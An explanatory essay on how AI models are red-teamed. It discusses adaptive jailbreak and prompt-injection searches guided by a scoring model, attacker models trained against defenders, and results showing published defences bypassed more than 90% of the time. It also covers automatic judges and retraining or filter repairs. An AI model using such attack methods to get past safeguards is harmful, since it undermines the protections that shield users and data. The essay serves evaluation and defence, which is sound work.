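The simplest automated test sends the model a fixed list of known attacks. A stronger test adapts its attacks to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the best prompts to propose more.

This is much like a fuzzer's loop, except that a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. A language model runs nearly the same code for every prompt, so code coverage gives an attacker little guidance. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacks is instead guided by another model, which scores each attempt from 1 to 10.

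Developers can also train a model to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. This training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same type.

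Human red-teamers range from contest entrants to specialists. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team combines people with automation. Its tools generate variations of a prompt, send them and score the answers, so the team can cover far more possibilities. People decide which harms matter for a particular product, plan attacks that use several of its parts, and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet.

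Some of the flaws the Microsoft team found had nothing to do with a language model. One AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, and a malicious video file could make the service reveal details of internal systems. An ordinary scanner that checks software versions might have caught this, so an AI product still needs the usual software tests.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

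The table shows some of the prompt-injection results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the model could still complete.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PromptGuard (a filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
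| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON appeared to block the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive search still got past both most of the time. PIGuard also nearly halved the amount of ordinary work the model could do.

Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. With a different underlying model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about MELON's design, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. PCI SSC's argument against black-box penetration tests seems to apply here too.

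These results don't show that current commercial models would fail as often. Most of the 12 defences were single measures from research papers, while large developers combine several. For certain kinds of request, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute's testers have still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

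### Whether people or programs attack better

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

That comparison is between one run of the search and up to several hundred people. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The ten professionals who tested the university network also found far more together than any one of them did.

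GPT-Red produced the opposite result. OpenAI's research summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The two results probably differ partly because Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. GPT-Red was also a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search, and it could try drafts on the target before submitting one.

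Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The contest couldn't test this because it supplied the scenarios and goals. As of late 2026, though, it is no longer safe to assume that people are better than the best automated attackers at finding attacks within a fixed scenario.

### Judging whether an attack succeeded

A successful prompt injection can be almost as easy to detect automatically as a crash. If the clinic's assistant emails a patient's record to a stranger, a program can detect it by checking the outgoing mail. But the automatic scoring in Nasr and colleagues' contest sometimes failed, and human judges decided appeals.

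Deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded usually requires judging whether the answer is harmful. Two sets of instructions for making a poison may look equally detailed, and only a chemist may be able to tell which one would work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models recognise hate speech well enough but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

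Large tests rely on such judges anyway, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Voting removes some random errors, but not errors that all three models share. Timm and colleagues used a better check, in which people labelled a set of answers to measure the automatic judge's error rates. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists its lack of human judges as a limitation.

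People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. After Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it is reasonable to ask whether an answer gives an attacker anything new.

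Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks based partly on whether other tools can find the same flaws. Its example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today the same model behaviour would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

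Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast AI harms with software vulnerabilities, which they describe as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. Severity is harder to rate than this suggests, given how often maintainers disagreed with Mythos Preview's ratings. But the difference in reproducibility is real. If an attack prompt works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

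### Repairing a model

One added check can fix the clinic's patient-record flaw, but a language model has no single line of code that causes a jailbreak. Its developer usually retrains it on examples of the attack or adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests and answers.

Retraining tends to lower an attack's success rate without reducing it to zero. OpenAI reports that one class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red had success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement can also be uneven. In expert-guided tests, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects.

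Filters have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as static analyzers. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's cybersecurity filter block some harmless requests to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. A developer could make almost any model look robust by blocking enough ordinary work, so a robustness figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

Some repairs are closer to ordinary patches. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute's testing led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that its responses included engineering fixes as well as further training of its filters. A change of design can give stronger protection. For example, the clinic's assistant could decide which actions to take before reading an uploaded letter, so that nothing in the letter could add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests because the attack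 was guaranteed to fail in most of the selected scenarios. But these defences work only for tasks the assistant can plan in advance.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can update a filter for every user at once, whereas many software makers have to wait for users to install a patch. This advantage doesn't extend to downloadable models, because an attacker can keep the old copy.

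### Counting flaws and reusing tests

The CVE program counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. This rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because retraining changes a model's responses to many prompts at once, and nobody can predict which ones.

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, which can form more than 100 million combinations. With expert guidance, they found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. These might come from a few underlying weaknesses or from dozens. Without a way to count distinct flaws, a tester can't calculate recall or meaningfully apply the capture-recapture formula.

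Old jailbreak tests also become less informative, because developers can train a model to resist the attacks on a fixed list, while real attackers will try something else. Such a list can still show whether old problems have returned, and OpenAI used one for this purpose on GPT-6 Astra, along with new automated attacks. A regression test for the patient-record flaw, by contrast, stays useful for years, because the server should always refuse that request.

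GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the earlier prompt-injection contest, apart from one result that the automatic scoring got wrong. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some succeeded, though fewer than 4%. Someone who saw only the results for the human-written attacks might have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

Wallace and colleagues therefore kept some attacks and whole areas of work out of GPT-5.6's training and used them to test it. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests, which used injections hidden in other material. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the types of injection differ, but a buyer would learn more from the held-out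 results.

### What different testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives an unusually full account of how much work its testers did. The table covers tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, then parts of longer attacks |
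| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one strategy, about five on another | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |

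None of these testers found a universal jailbreak that reliably completed long attacks. The public bounty and most of the work by outside companies used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, so those results are indirect evidence about Fable 5.

The 100,000 attempts in the table took an average of about 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick guesses, and the total is weaker evidence than it looks. The entrants also couldn't automate their attacks through the model's programming interface, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, as a real attacker might by starting a new conversation.

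The UK institute made progress within hours, but its testers weren't necessarily better than the bounty hunters. Single questions are easier than the long tasks in the bounty, and the institute warned that the time and effort it spent did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

### Which lessons carry over from software

When an automated test of an AI model or other software finds nothing, the result covers only the attacks the tool can try. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, but the UK institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests. However, Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses,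 so their toolkit could easily have missed the experts' jailbreak.

Even within the toolkit's reach, many universal jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. If those were a fair sample and none worked, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal jailbreaks. That could still be as many as 300,000 out of 100 million combinations.

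Running the same search for longer also seems to add little when attacking AI models. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries per scenario, but its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200. They think several independent runs would do better than one longer run.

The evidence that different methods find different failures is weaker for AI models than for software. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the experts did best in the same subjects as the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two vulnerable models. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not expose new ones. However, both approaches used the same 67 components, so the experts had little chance to find a different kind of failure. A better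 test would let experts write their own attacks and then check whether the tool could have produced them.

The practice of counting known flaws and the idea that a specific flaw can be fixed permanently apply poorly to AI models. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. The same is true of nearly all software testing, but a software team can at least show which flaws it has fixed, while an AI developer can often show only that the known attacks now work less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, so that attacks take more resources than they are worth.

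### What a well-supported claim would report

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that people use the term "red-teaming" for very different activities, and proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Evidence on AI models and experience with software suggest that a robustness claim should include at least the following.

| What to report | Why it matters | Basis |
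|---|---|---|
| Types of attack and subjects tested | One model took five hours to break in one subject and ten minutes in others | One tester's experience |
| Access to the model | Bounty entrants couldn't automate attacks or go back after a block | Inference |
| Hours and attempts for each kind of tester | 100,000 attempts can mean 36 seconds each | Inference |
| Testers' skill | One contestant beat the automated search, and two did worse | Measured, but on three people |
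| Whether attackers knew the defence and could adapt to it | Success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% | Measured |
| Who or what judged success, and how often it was wrong | Automatic judges are less reliable in specialised fields | Testers' experience |
| Harmless work that the safeguards block | PIGuard cut completed tasks from 74% to 39% | Measured |

For the clinic's assistant, such a claim might read:

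> In May, four testers with at least five years' experience spent 300 hours trying to make the assistant disclose patient records. They knew how its filter worked and could restart conversations. An automated attacker made 50,000 further attempts and adapted to the assistant's responses. Three attacks succeeded, all through uploaded letters. We retrained the filter, and the same testers spent another 60 hours attacking the new version without success. A program checked every outgoing message for test patients' records, and a doctor reviewed a sample of 500 conversations for leaks the program had missed. The filter wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary questions. We did not test attacks through images.

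These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that they would be enough. None of the studies here tested whether claims this detailed predict how well a model resists real attackers.

The best mix of automated and human attacks must also be inferred, because none of the studies compared different mixes at the same total cost. The software industry's habit of running cheap tools first seems sensible for AI models too. The human experts who follow should know how the safeguards work and be free to choose their own goals. As automated attackers improve, people should probably spend less time rewording prompts and more time looking for new kinds of harm and checking the automatic judge.
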